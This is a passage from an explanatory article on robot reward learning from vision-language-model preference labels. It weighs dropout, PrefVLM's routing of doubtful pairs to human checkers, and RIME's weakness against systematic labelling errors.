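Success rose on every task, and most on Plate Slide, where Gemini had labelled over a third of the pairs equal. But each result averages only four runs, and the differences are similar in size to the variation between runs, so the consistent direction across tasks is more convincing than any single gain.

Training on ties treats them as evidence that the two segments are equally good, which is a mistake if the VLM labelled the pair a tie because it couldn't determine which was better. Removing the pair avoids that error but adds no information about a collision that the frames don't show.

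The second defence was *dropout*, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. This makes it harder for the network to memorise individual labels, so stray errors should have less influence. The researchers tried four rates:

| Share of units switched off | Average success on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66.2% |
| 25% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.2% |
| 50% | 64.9% |

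The best dropout rate varied from task to task, and the differences between rates were again small compared with the variation between runs. The test also had no setting without dropout, so it is stronger evidence that the rate may matter than that dropout protects against wrong labels.

At best, dropout suppresses only errors that look like exceptions. If a VLM prefers the rougher attempt whenever the drawer ends up slightly wider open, its errors form a regular pattern, which a network with dropout can learn just as well as it learns a correct pattern. VARP's extra loss term is similarly limited because it changes the reward for the current policy but adds no evidence about the path.

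### Sending doubtful labels to a person

A person can supply missing evidence, but checking every label would defeat the purpose of using a VLM. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes PrefVLM, a method in which people label only the doubtful pairs.

The method starts with LIV, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, much like CLIP. For each pair of 50-step segments, it adds up the scores of all the frames and prefers the segment with the higher total. The program then compares this label with the prediction of the reward model it is training:

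- If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label.
- If the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.001, it flips the label.
- If the disagreement lies between these limits, it may send the pair to a person.

The human labels train the reward model and two small networks added to LIV. These networks also learn to predict the robot's action from two consecutive frames. Without this second task, success rose at first and later fell. Ghosh and colleagues think this happened because the human labels came from the robot's early behaviour and became less relevant as the policy changed.

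On five Meta-World tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. Starting from a LIV model already tuned on a related task reduced the number of human labels needed to 500 in two tests, one of which moved from closing a door to closing a drawer. Ghosh and colleagues call these labels human feedback but don't specify whether people or a script provided them, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes by a human checker.

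Without human labels, LIV's labels and the automatic filter brought no significant improvement, because the reward model learned from bad labels and the filter then used that model to select which labels to trust. Choosing pairs at random for human checks worked better than PEBBLE with the same number of human labels, but not as well as choosing doubtful pairs.

A follow-up, *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), extended the tests to eight tasks. The method needed about 50% less oracle feedback than PEBBLE on most tasks, and 80% less on opening a drawer. In the best case, after training on a related task, it matched PEBBLE's performance with 2,500 labels, while PEBBLE used 25,000.

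They also had Gemini 1.5 Pro do the checking in place of a person, using RL-VLM-F's single images. On the tasks they tried, they got similar or better results with half as many queries. But the checker, whether a model or a person, has to see the recording or other evidence about the path to repair errors caused by missing motion.

The choice of which pairs to send to a person also matters. Suppose LIV's labels consistently favour rough attempts and the reward model has learned the same preference. The two then agree, so the program keeps the wrong labels without sending them to a person. PrefVLM's filter detects disagreement, which is a good sign of a random error, but it can miss errors that LIV and the reward model share.

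Li and colleagues tested this weakness in RIME, the earlier filtering method on which PrefVLM's filter is based. They flipped the labels on the pairs where the reward model's prediction was closest to the wrong label. On a simulated running robot with 40% of labels wrong, the average return fell to 26, compared with 309 for random flips. But on a walking robot, these errors did less harm than random flips at every error rate. The effect evidently depends on the task, and a filter that works well against random flips may do little against other errors.

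A program could reduce this risk by also sending a person randomly chosen pairs with their full recordings. If hidden collisions had reversed 20% of the labels, 50 random checks would find about 10 errors, even if the reward model's predictions matched all the wrong labels. But the corrections would help only if the reward model's inputs reveal the collision. If the robot is invisible in the input images, for example, the reward model may be unable to distinguish contact from no contact.
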